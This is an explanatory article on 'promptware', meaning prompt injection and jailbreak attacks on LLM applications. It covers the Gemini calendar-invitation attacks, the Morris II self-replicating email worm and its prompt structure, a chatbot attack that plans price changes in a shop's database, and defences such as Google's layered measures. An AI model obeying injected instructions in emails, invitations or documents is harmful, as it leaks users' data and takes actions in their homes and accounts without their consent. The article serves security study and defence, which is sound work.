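# Promptware: treating malicious prompts as malware in applications built on language models

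## What promptware is and how a prompt can attack an application

Three security researchers put instructions for Google's Gemini assistant in the title of a meeting invitation and sent it to one of their own Google accounts. When the account's owner asked the assistant about upcoming meetings and then thanked it, the assistant switched on the boiler in the owner's flat. Other invitations caused it to open the windows and turn on the lights.

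Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, call this promptware, meaning text, image or audio input engineered to make an application's language model carry out malicious activity with the application's data, tools and permissions. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi introduced the name in 2024. They and later collaborators argue that engineers should study and defend against such prompts as they do malware (software written to do harm). Because of how these applications work, the attack in the boiler case needed only an invitation, and nobody had to steal a password or install anything on the owner's phone.

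### From text to action

A language model by itself only produces text. It repeatedly computes which fragment of text (a "token") is likely to come next, given the text so far, and adds it. An application wraps ordinary software around the model. *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) identifies the features of such an application that matter for security. The application takes in input, includes it in the query it sends to the model, usually by appending it to a prompt the developers wrote in advance, and uses the model's output to choose its next step. One of the paper's examples is a program that drafts email replies. The developers' prompt instructs the model to act as an email assistant and answer the message that follows, the program adds the incoming message, and the model returns a draft.

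A model's context is everything it processes when it produces an answer. In a current assistant, this includes the developers' instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and content that the application has fetched. Many applications fetch content using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of documents or old emails for passages similar to the query and adds the best matches to the context. Text written by strangers therefore routinely enters the context.

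The model's output can trigger actions because developers connect the model to tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that deletes a calendar event. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary code executes it. An agent is a model-driven component that takes actions this way. In a common design that Cohen and colleagues call "Plan & Execute", the model receives the task and a description of the available tools, then returns a sequence of steps. The application runs the steps in order, often calling the model again between them. In the Gemini assistants, a model called the orchestrator interacted with the user and made the plan, while separate agents handled Gmail, Calendar, Google Home and other services. Each agent's output went back into the orchestrator's context. In the boiler attack, the event title entered that context as calendar data, and the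 orchestrator then called the Google Home agent.

A harmless example shows the same path. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the latest message, in which a caterer confirms lunch for twelve on Thursday. The email also contains a line asking any assistant that processes it to recommend the lemon tart. The application joins the developers' instruction to summarise, the user's request and the caterer's message into one context. A good summary would report the lunch booking and perhaps mention that the email contains an odd line meant for software. The model may instead recommend the tart in its summary, and the user, who never opened the email, will take this for the assistant's own advice. The same technique would be an attack if the line promoted a link to a fake login page, or if it made an assistant with an email tool send messages.

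### Why the model does not keep instructions apart from data

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" for this weakness on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which a line inside a text for translation made OpenAI's model GPT-3 print something else instead of the translation. Willison attributed the weakness to developers building prompts by joining strings together. He compared it to SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a program pastes a user's entry into a database command and a hostile entry adds a command of its own. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the entry separately, so that the database never executes the entry. Willison hoped language models could similarly take instructions and data separately, but by April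 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is hard to prevent. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a safeguard can enforce the boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary and only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, or mark which parts of the context are data, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between the two. He doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider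 can induce it to misuse.

Developers wrap each part of the context in tags that mark it as the user's words, the output of a tool, the model's own reasoning and so on. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these tags matter inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical passages in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only what the tags contribute. Then they applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. For passages in the style of the model's reasoning, the tags made almost no difference. These passages registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85 percent under the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words.

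The confusion measured in a model's internal activations seems to be related to its behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2 percent where measured confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

Models also mix up sources when nobody is attacking them. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models a pasted text to edit, with a casual remark from the user typed underneath. When only a line break separated the remark from the text, every model worked the remark into its edit some of the time, at rates from 7.7 to 66.7 percent. One turned a user's complaint about a bad night's sleep into part of a technical question. An extra blank line did not help. Putting markers around the pasted text lowered the rate in 19 of the 20 models, from 19 to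 2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32 to 11.7 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding an instruction to leave out anything beyond the markers brought both to zero. These results are encouraging for ordinary editing, but the remarks in this test contained no requests, whereas an attacker chooses words to make the model act on them.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection means getting an attacker's instructions into the text a model processes. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the application. In indirect injection, the attacker puts them in content such as an email or a web page, and the user is usually the victim.

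Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4 by planting instructions where an application would later retrieve them. On a web page, these instructions could be invisible to a human visitor. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, wrote that prompts could now "act as malware", and described worms that would spread through email assistants. The central idea of promptware is therefore older than its name, and Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested the predicted worm in 2024 by building Morris II.

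A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what its training or instructions would have it refuse. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by function, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Injection puts the attacker's instructions into the model's context, and jailbreaking overcomes the refusal that might follow. Some attacks need only injection. For example, an assistant that controls a house will turn on the boiler whenever its user asks, so an injected request to do the same gives the model little reason to refuse.

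### Three definitions of promptware

In their work on promptware, Cohen and colleagues argued that a jailbreak can turn a model against the application it runs in when that application acts on the model's output, and companies were now building such applications. They granted that jailbreaking a chatbot that only talks does little harm, and that security experts had some reason to dismiss such jailbreaks. Researchers had found many ways to make a chatbot curse at its user or explain how to make explosives, but users gain nothing from being insulted and can already find the dangerous information on the web.

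The August 2024 definition follows from that argument. It describes PromptWare (their spelling at the time) as a user input that combines a jailbreaking command, which makes the model comply, with further commands to force the output that triggers the malicious activity. They called it "0-click polymorphic malware". A zero-click attack needs no action from the victim, and "polymorphic" means that the attacker can reword the prompt to suit the aim and the target.

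By 2025 the definition no longer included a jailbreak. Nassi and colleagues define promptware as text, image or audio prompts "engineered to behave like malware", and they count both an application and its users as targets. This definition covers the boiler case, but it is vaguer than the earlier one because it doesn't specify which resemblances to malware count. With the earlier definition, one could inspect a prompt for a jailbreak and a set of commands. The same paper also defines a narrower type, the targeted promptware attack, in which the attacker sends an indirect injection to a chosen victim in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared file.

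In a talk that October, *From prompt injection to Promptware*, Nassi said prompt injection had grown into promptware, "a new class of malware". In 2026, Brodt and colleagues, including the security writer Bruce Schneier, defined promptware as "prompt-initiated malware" that exploits the application's language model. Their definition keeps most of the 2025 wording and adds that the prompt works by abusing the application's context, permissions and functionality.

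They also say for the first time what promptware is not. A buffer overflow, in which oversized input overwrites a program's memory, does not qualify even if the program contains a language model, because no prompt starts the attack and the model does none of the damage. This exclusion is useful even to people who will not accept "malware" as the word for a piece of text, because it gives an investigator two things to check: whether a prompt began the attack, and whether the model carried it out. Jailbreaking returns as one stage in a seven-stage kill chain, and prompt injection is now only the first stage. Attackers may skip stages.

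### What the attacker needs, and what limits the harm

The threat model behind this work, meaning its assumptions about the attacker, is modest. The attacker can get input to the model by typing into a chatbot, sending an email or an invitation, sharing a file, or publishing a page that an application will retrieve. For the attacks on Gemini, Nassi and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the victim's email address. The attacker needs no password, access to the model's internals, cluster of graphics processors, or training in adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that make such systems fail. Nassi and colleagues estimate that an attack takes about the skill of a computing graduate with a laptop and less than a day of preparation. The victim only has to do something ordinary, like asking what is on the calendar.

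Attacks vary more in how much the attacker must know about the application. Cohen and colleagues tested both extremes. In one experiment, the attacker knows the queries that the application sends to its model, perhaps from taking the program apart. In the other, the attacker has no such knowledge and relies on the model to infer where it is running and what it could damage. The Gemini attacks fall in between. Nassi and colleagues count the email address as the only thing the attacker must find out in advance, but their boiler invitation named the Google Home agent, so someone had studied how the assistant works beforehand, which anyone with an account can do.

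The victim depends on whether the injection is direct or indirect. Direct injection typically harms the business behind the application, such as a shop whose chatbot grants a discount it should not. With indirect injection, the victim is the user, and there may be many of them. Brodt and colleagues point out that one poisoned page can reach everyone whose application retrieves it.

An application's own powers always limit the damage an attack can do. An assistant with no connection to the house cannot open a window or turn on the boiler. Even without tools, a model that only summarises can still mislead its reader, as Greshake and colleagues warned. David C advises developers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text,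 its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant that has just processed a stranger's invitation should not be able to turn on the heating, because the stranger can't.

Nassi and colleagues set out these modest requirements because they thought the industry overestimated what an attacker needs. In their view, companies rated such attacks as low risk because they believed an attacker would need rare expertise, expensive hardware and inside access. Nassi and colleagues also cited overconfidence in the security of deployed systems, academic attacks that failed to transfer to real products, and the small number of attacks in the wild. The last reason was fair in 2025 but has weakened since. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to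 manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them. The finding does not establish how often assistants comply, but it does show that the attempts no longer come only from researchers.

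## Laboratory experiments: the Morris II worm and two attacks of 2024

In 2023 Greshake and colleagues predicted worms that would spread through email assistants, and by March 2024 one existed. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, described Morris II, a prompt that travels from one email assistant to the next inside the text the assistants write. They named it after the Morris worm of 1988, the first worm on the internet, because students at Cornell developed both. A worm is malware that copies itself, moves to new machines and does some harm on each. Morris II contains no program code and relies on the assistants to copy it, move it and do the harm.

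### How the worm spreads

In a January 2025 revision of their paper, Cohen and colleagues list four features that put an application at risk: it takes in messages from other people, stores them automatically, retrieves stored messages when it writes, and exchanges messages with other users of the same application. They judged that the email assistants in Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Workspace had all four.

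Suppose an attacker emails Anna, and her assistant adds the message to its store of her mail. The message does nothing until a week later, when Anna asks the assistant to draft an email to Ben. The assistant searches the store for related messages and puts the best matches, including the attacker's email, into the model's context. The model writes the draft she wanted, then adds a copy of the attacker's text and a list of private details from her other emails. Anna sends the draft, and Ben's assistant stores it. The next time Ben's assistant retrieves that message, the same thing can happen to him. The worm can also spread through replies, when the assistant retrieves the stored message while answering someone else's email.

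Cohen and colleagues call the attacker's text an adversarial self-replicating prompt. It has three parts: a jailbreak (j), an instruction to copy the prompt into the output (r), and an instruction to do something malicious (m). If G is the model and ‖ means joining texts end to end, the prompt satisfies:

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

Here pre and suf are any harmless text before and after the prompt, and p₂ is the payload, which is whatever the malicious instruction produced. Because j, r and m come out unchanged, the model's output is another prompt rather than the data an ordinary prompt produces, and it can serve as the next assistant's input. The payload differs between mailboxes because each holds different mail. Cohen and colleagues think only the jailbreak is hard to write, and people share working jailbreaks online.

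The attacker never receives the private details, so could not use this attack to obtain data for extortion. The prompt changes what the model writes, but the application and its user still control where the email goes, so Anna's details reach Ben. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the attacker's aim as embarrassing people, or spamming them if the malicious instruction is to add an advertisement or a link.

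Cohen and colleagues call Morris II a zero-click worm because nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the application must still store, retrieve and process the message automatically. If the assistant only writes drafts, the user also has to send one.

### How well it spread

To avoid releasing a worm, Cohen and colleagues wrote their own email assistant and filled it with messages from a public archive of the energy company Enron's email. They built a store of 100 emails, half received and half sent, for each of 20 randomly chosen employees, then added the worm. Most of the tests used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

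The worm does nothing until the assistant retrieves it, and retrieval depends on how closely the email resembles what the user is writing about. Cohen and colleagues tried five harmless openings of 63 words each. When the assistant retrieved 70 percent of the store, it picked up the worm 77.1 percent of the time if the email began with the first paragraph of Enron's Wikipedia article, but only 19.5 percent of the time if it began with a friendly greeting. They conclude that naming an organisation makes it easier to target, but the Wikipedia opening did only slightly better than the average email, which would be retrieved 70 percent of the time, while the greeting did far worse. The rate also varied with the software used to measure similarity. With 60 percent of the store retrieved, it ranged from 19.9 to 57.1 percent for the Wikipedia opening across the systems for which they give figures.

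Next they tested the whole cycle in 3,000 trials, divided equally among writing a new email from a subject line, expanding a user's draft, and answering a received email. The combined success rate is the product of the rates of retrieval, copying, and data leakage. With 20 emails in the context, it was around 20 percent for expanded drafts and replies. It was lower for emails written from a subject line, because the subjects did not mention Enron, so the assistant retrieved the worm less often.

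From this 20 percent, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm should reach a new host every five emails. This is an average (1 ÷ 0.2 = 5). If the emails are independent, the chance that none of five passes on the worm is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The calculation assumes that each recipient uses a similar assistant and isn't already infected, and that the sender doesn't edit the draft. The first assumption is reasonable in a company where everyone uses the same software, but less so for email in general.

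A worm must also survive repeated copying. Cohen and colleagues put the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passed the worm through each order, using the email generated for one employee as the message received by the next. The model copied the prompt exactly and leaked data more than 90 percent of the time up to the 11th hop. If a damaged copy stays damaged, fewer than one in a hundred copying steps went wrong. By the 20th hop, the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80 percent, depending on how many emails were in the context.

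In the hop test, the researchers placed the worm in the context each time, so the test assumes that retrieval succeeds. Failed retrievals would affect the worm's speed more than its survival, because a stored email has another chance to be retrieved whenever the user writes something. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) has since studied retrieval as a separate problem for indirect injection, and its test tasks include a similar email worm.

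The scoring counted a copy only if it was identical to the original. A slightly altered prompt might work just as well, so the copying rates are a lower bound. The scoring of the payload was more lenient, requiring only one genuine private item in the output. In a separate test, the researchers set the worm to collect only email addresses. With 10 emails in the context, 26 percent of the addresses in the output appeared nowhere in those emails, and with 100 emails, 37 percent did not appear. Gemini 1.5 Flash often made up an address to match a person's name.

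The results also depended on the model. With 10 emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the worm and leaked data about 100 percent of the time at the 20th hop, compared with 64 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model that follows instructions well may spread the worm more reliably because it can copy the text exactly, unless it refuses.

### A guardrail that looks for copying

Cohen and colleagues also built a defence, the Virtual Donkey, named after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. It relies on the worm having to copy itself. After the model writes a draft, the defence compares the draft with each email in the context, using three standard measures of overlapping text. A small classifier uses the highest score on each measure to decide whether the draft contains a worm. If it does, the application warns the user, who chooses whether to send the draft. The check doesn't call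 a language model again, so it is fast and takes little compute.

On Enron emails with the same worm as in training, the Virtual Donkey caught every worm (a true-positive rate of 1.0) and raised false alarms on 1.5 percent of ordinary emails (a false-positive rate of 0.015). At that rate, a user with 1,000 ordinary drafts and one carrying a worm would get 16 warnings, only one of them real. After enough false warnings, people may stop reading them. The 1.5 percent figure also depends on a threshold adjusted to this test. At the classifier's default threshold, the false-positive rate was 2.8 percent.

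They then changed the worm's payload, its jailbreak, and finally the emails around it, without retraining the classifier.

| Test | Worms caught at default setting | False alarms at default setting | False alarms if set to catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, original worm | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| New payload: replies in a cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New payload: phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
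| New payload: advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| 20 new jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails, original worm | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

Cohen and colleagues call the guardrail robust against unseen worms. At the default setting, that is mostly right for Enron mail, but on a different person's correspondence the guardrail missed about one worm in 16 and flagged about one ordinary email in eight. The perfect detection reported in their abstract does not carry over, because on four of the five new tests, catching every worm would mean flagging about half or more of all ordinary emails. The last column may understate the guardrail's performance, though. Cohen and colleagues labelled a draft as a worm whenever the worm was in the context, so the hardest cases may include drafts that couldn't spread the worm because the model never copied it into them.

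The researchers did not test the guardrail against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts the prompt, and they describe it as making attacks harder, not as a complete defence. It also covers only attacks that copy themselves, so it would not have stopped the invitation that turned on the boiler, which worked without copying itself.

Cohen and colleagues also considered simpler defences. An assistant could store mail only from known senders, or only messages the user has answered. That would keep out many worms but leave the assistant with less mail to draw on. A second language model could inspect every draft, though this adds cost and delay.

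### How the worm changed between 2024 and 2025

In March 2024, Cohen and colleagues ran a smaller and more varied first version of the experiment, testing the text worm on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro with 50 emails from one author's academic account. They found that putting more emails in the context made the assistant more likely to retrieve the worm but made the model less likely to copy it. With 5 to 15 emails, Gemini Pro copied the worm and leaked data every time, but the assistant retrieved the worm for only 5 to 10 percent of incoming messages. With 35 or more, the assistant retrieved it most of the time, but the model copied it and leaked data in at most 30 percent of cases. The worm spread fastest with 20 to 30 emails, reaching a new host once in every two to five messages received. They tried each setting on only 25 incoming emails.

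That version also included a worm in a picture. The researchers took a shop's promotional email, which the open model LLaVA had classified as spam, and made tiny changes to the pixels of its image. The model then classified the email as one to forward, and the assistant sent it to contacts that the model selected, spreading both the worm and the unwanted advertisement. To calculate the changes, an attacker needs a copy of the target model or a similar one, though changes calculated on a similar model may not work on the target. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often this worm spread because, they argued, forced forwarding guarantees that it will. The January 2025 revision omits the picture worm and leaves inputs other than text to future work.

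For CCS 2025, a computer security conference, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) renamed the worm RAGworm and the guardrail DonkeyRail. They report that each infected client compromises 20 new clients within one to three days, depending on how many emails its user sends. At the earlier rate of one new host in five emails, that would take 100 emails, which is a lot for most people to send in three days. The guardrail has a false-positive rate of 0.017, close to the earlier figure, and adds 7.6 to 38.3 milliseconds of delay.

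In the earlier versions, the researchers attacked only software they had written. Their code repository for the conference paper lists a full demonstration of the worm on Google's Workspace assistant, so by 2025 they had also attacked a commercial product. The demonstration shows that the steps can work there, but not that the rates from the Enron tests still hold.

### The endless loop and the shop chatbot

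In August 2024, Cohen and colleagues introduced the name PromptWare and demonstrated two attacks that each stay inside a single application. Both targets were "Plan & Execute" programs that the researchers had built themselves.

The first target was an email assistant that finds a free date for a meeting, drafts a reply, and checks that the reply is safe to send. If the check fails, the assistant rewrites the draft and checks it again. An attacker who knows this plan sends an email that makes the model include political commentary and a copy of the attacker's instructions in its reply. The checking step rejects the draft. The rewriting step then gives the model the rejected draft, instructions included, and the model produces more political commentary. This loop repeats indefinitely, so the user never gets a reply to send and the application keeps making paid calls to the model. As with the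 earlier self-replicating prompt, the instructions copy themselves, but here each copy goes to the next step of the same program. Cohen and colleagues recommend limiting the number of calls, which would end the loop.

For the second attack, the attacker knows nothing about the application's design. Cohen and colleagues call this the Advanced PromptWare Threat, after "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled intruder who stays in a network for a long time. The target was a shop's chatbot that turns customers' requests into database commands. Posing as a customer, the attacker types a jailbreak followed by general questions that do not mention shops or databases. The attack has six steps:

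1. Jailbreak the model.
2. Have it work out what kind of application it is running in.
3. Have it identify valuable information or systems within reach.
4. Have it list harmful actions that are possible there.
5. Have it choose one.
6. Have it carry out that action.

In the demonstration, the model identified the application as a shopping assistant, chose to change the prices, and wrote a command to cut the price of every product by 10 percent. The chatbot was designed to run whatever command the model wrote. The attacker needed no inside knowledge because the developers' prompt described the database to the model, including the names of its tables and columns.

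When the model surveyed its surroundings, it listed credit card numbers and medical records among the data it could reach. It had invented both, since the developers' prompt described only a table of products and a table of customers' balances and contact details. The mistake did not affect the attack because the final command used a real table and column. A longer plan built on an invented asset would probably have failed.

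Cohen and colleagues give transcripts for both attacks but no success rates, so it is unclear how many attempts an attacker would need. They also anticipate the objection that a real shop's database would refuse a price change from a chatbot. They reply that they wanted to show that a model could plan and attempt the attack in an unfamiliar application, and that database security is a separate matter. The reply is fair, but the shop can still prevent this particular loss with an ordinary permission setting, even if the jailbreak works every time.

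### From the laboratory to real products

A person who reads the draft has a good chance of stopping Morris II. In an example from the January 2025 revision, the draft contains a two-sentence business reply followed by a full copy of the worm and a numbered list of phone numbers and other personal details. Cohen and colleagues accept that a user could notice this, and that hiding the prompt would still leave the leaked data visible. In the March 2024 version, they objected that users should not have to make up for a system's weaknesses, and that nobody checks the output of a fully automatic assistant. The second objection is stronger, because the worm's chances of spreading depend on how many people let an assistant send email they haven't read.

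Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced every commercial model in these tests, and nobody appears to have published results of the 20-hop test on 2026 models. The percentages therefore describe 2024 models in a purpose-built program. The route through the store, the context and the draft depends on the application's design, so a newer model can block it only by refusing to follow the copied instructions.

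Cohen and colleagues reported the worm to OpenAI and Google before publication. On 30 January 2024, Google classified the findings as "intended behavior", and Cohen and colleagues themselves wrote that the worm did not result from a bug in the models. After more emails, however, Google's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, asked for a meeting to discuss the impact on Gemini and possible defences. OpenAI said it was making its systems "more resilient", as PC Gamer reported in *An AI worm has been developed*.

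In the same March 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues predicted that such worms would appear in real products and cause significant harm, "maybe even in the next two-three years", though they hoped to be wrong. They reasoned that the infrastructure and the jailbreaks already existed, that companies were putting language models into cars, phones and operating systems, and that attacks only improve.

The three years end in March 2027, and the prediction about products has already come true. In July 2026, Willison's *AI Worming through Word* described how Håkon Måløy had made a self-replicating prompt work in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. When someone uses a document with hidden instructions as source material, Copilot may alter the new document and copy the instructions into it. The new document can then infect others without the original. Readers cannot see the instructions, according to *A security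 researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026), though a careful reader would notice those in a Morris II email. This worm was also a researcher's demonstration, and it has not yet caused the significant harm that Cohen and colleagues predicted.

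## Attacks on Google's Gemini assistants and Google's response

The Morris II experiments ran mostly on software the researchers had written themselves. In early 2025, Nassi and colleagues attacked three products already in public use: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app, and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They describe 14 scenarios, with outcomes ranging from unwanted advertising to a live video feed of the victim.

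The researchers attacked only their own Google accounts, so other people's data and homes were not affected. But because they also played the victims, they knew what to ask the assistant and when. The recorded demonstrations show that the attacks could work on Google's real systems, but the paper has no success rates, so it is unclear how often they would fail.

### From invitation to action

The attacks follow the same path as the one on the boiler. The user asks about meetings or email, an agent fetches the attacker's text, and the text enters the orchestrator's context. In most of the demonstrations, the harmful action came one message later, when the user replied to the assistant. Gemini's design kept the agents' contexts separate and let only the orchestrator start an agent, but the injected text bypassed this separation.

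Nassi and colleagues sort the attacks into five classes:

| Class | What the attacker makes the assistant do | Example outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Give harmful answers during one conversation | Google Assistant read out abuse and a false medical diagnosis |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Save something that affects later conversations | Disinformation in future answers |
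| Tool misuse | Misuse the agent that fetched the poisoned text | Gemini deleted an event from the user's calendar |
| Automatic agent invocation | Start a different agent | Gemini opened the windows in the user's flat |
| Automatic app invocation | Open another app on the phone | Gemini opened Zoom and streamed video of the user to the attacker |

App invocation works only on Android, where Gemini can open other apps. Nassi and colleagues call it on-device lateral movement because the attack starts in the assistant and continues in an app with its own permissions, such as Zoom's access to the camera. Morris II, by contrast, moved between different people's assistants. Brodt and colleagues later classified the Zoom attack as spyware.

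The researchers took less data than some of the outcomes suggest. The theft of meeting data captured six event titles, and the email theft captured one subject line. They located the user from the phone's internet address, which typically gives only a town or neighbourhood. An attacker could repeat these thefts or ask for more data.

Nassi and colleagues also write that they recorded demonstrations of all 14 threats, but this does not quite match the rest of their paper. For disinformation, they relied on earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had shown how to plant false memories in Gemini, and they did not repeat it. They never ran the worm, but argued that the email theft could become one if the attacker's server collected the victim's contacts and sent each of them the same poisoned email. Such a worm would deliver private data to the attacker, which Morris II could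 not do, but nobody tested whether it would spread from one victim to the next. Phishing required less extrapolation, because Gemini had recommended a crowdfunding page and given the user a link to it, and a link to a fake login page would work the same way.

### Half a click, and a calendar setting

Nassi and colleagues call these "1/2-click" attacks because they fall between one click and zero. The victim has to ask Gemini about meetings or email, but people check both several times a day without any prompting from the attacker. The label is fair for someone who checks through Gemini, but a person who opens the calendar directly doesn't trigger the attack and might notice the strange meeting title.

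The researchers expected true zero-click versions of the attacks to follow, aimed at software that runs a model on each message as it arrives, such as the notification summaries on Apple's devices. They also warned of untargeted attacks. For example, someone could list a fake restaurant on Google Maps with instructions in its name, then wait for people nearby to ask Gemini where to eat.

An invitation must also reach the calendar before Gemini can fetch it. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the invitation by email. Either of the stricter settings may keep a stranger's invitation out. Nassi and colleagues reply that most people probably keep the default, and that Google discourages the known-sender option by warning that it may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. Some victims would know their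 attacker anyway, such as a spouse who wants to track them or a former friend planning a burglary.

These are reasonable arguments, but Nassi and colleagues have no figures for how many people use each setting. A better reply is that, in their experiments, they also launched Zoom and stole email data by putting instructions in the subject line of an email, and calendar settings do not block emails.

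### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues hoped to change how the industry viewed language models, much as a 2015 remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee had changed how it viewed connected cars. They also adapted a risk assessment procedure from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, for a private person who uses an assistant for email, meetings and home appliances. The procedure involves listing threats and rating each by its impact and likelihood.

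A threat's impact is the worst of four ratings: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Turning on the boiler has a moderate impact because it slightly affects the user's home. Opening the windows has a critical impact, mainly because someone could photograph the user indoors. Likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy). The table shows the scores for most of the attacks, along with the scores Nassi and colleagues assigned on the assumption that Google had added their proposed defences.

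| Factor | Attack as demonstrated | With proposed defences (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (a doctorate in AI) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the defences work) |
| Preparation | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
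| User interaction | 2 (a frequent request) | 2 (a frequent request) |

For the attacks as demonstrated, the average is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5. An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". Phishing gets 0 for user interaction because the victim still has to type in a password or card number, which lowers its average to 2.17, or "likely". A matrix then combines impact with likelihood to give a level of risk.

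"Very likely" here means "easy to carry out". None of the six factors covers how often Gemini obeys the injected instructions or how many people would want to try such an attack.

Nassi and colleagues report that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Their own list has four critical risks, two very high, four high, three medium and one low, which puts 10 out of 14, or 71 percent, in that range. They do not explain the 73 percent figure, but they may have counted video streaming twice because they demonstrated it through both an invitation and an email, which would give 11 out of 15.

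The two-point difference matters little. It matters more that the ten attacks ranked high or above include the worm and phishing, which the researchers did not run. The share is otherwise fairly robust. If the attacks scored one point lower on any factor, most would drop from "very likely" to "likely", but the same ten would still rank high or above.

The scores with defences are much shakier. Nassi and colleagues proposed five measures:

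- keeping the agents' contexts separate;
- limiting chains of agents and tool calls;
- checking inputs and outputs with simple rules;
- asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside data;
- comparing what the assistant would do with and without that data.

The researchers then estimated what an attacker would need to get past the defences. The new average is (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely", and no threat remains above medium risk. These reductions are estimates, because the researchers did not build the defences and test them against attacks.

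There are reasons to doubt this judgement. Nassi and colleagues gave all five classes the same scores, although they list only one of the five measures as a defence against tool misuse and all five as defences against agent invocation. Gemini already had one of the measures, the separation between agents, when the attacks succeeded. The average score is also very close to the threshold for "moderately likely". If an attacker needed only one graphics processor instead of a cluster, the average would be 1.33, which is past that threshold, and six threats would return to high risk, including video streaming and the opening of windows. The scores also describe an attacker who has to invent a way past the defences. Until Google blocks that method, others could copy it without a doctorate or months of preparation.

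### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 through its bug bounty programme. Google asked for 90 days to develop defences and met the researchers online on 6 March. In June it asked them to include a statement in their paper, which came out in August.

According to Google's statement, the company now asks users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, handles suspicious links more strictly, and uses classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google tested these changes by rerunning prompts from the research along with many variations, but the statement includes no success rates.

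Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), a post from 13 June, describes Gemini's defences and thanks the three researchers by name. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove the affected content before Gemini answers. Google adds reminders around the remaining content, telling the model to stick to the user's task. Another filter removes suspicious links from the answer, and Gemini may ask for confirmation before a risky action, such as deleting a calendar event. If a defence blocks an attack, the user gets a notice with a link to more information.

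Google had also been training Gemini to resist indirect injection. A month earlier, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) had announced a white paper on how the company made Gemini 2.5 more secure. The assistants in the study ran on older models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro. Google did not expect training to be enough, and SC Media quoted the company as saying that resisting indirect injection would need defences "at each layer of an AI system stack".

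The layers have different weaknesses. A classifier or a trained model can miss an attack that is worded in a new way. Asking the user to confirm an action works however the attacker words the instructions, because ordinary code can require the confirmation before opening a window. But it depends on the user paying attention, and it does not stop the assistant from reading abuse or false information aloud. Nassi and colleagues excluded a countdown with a cancel button from their risk calculation because it would leave prevention to the user, yet one of the measures they counted relies on the user's confirmation.

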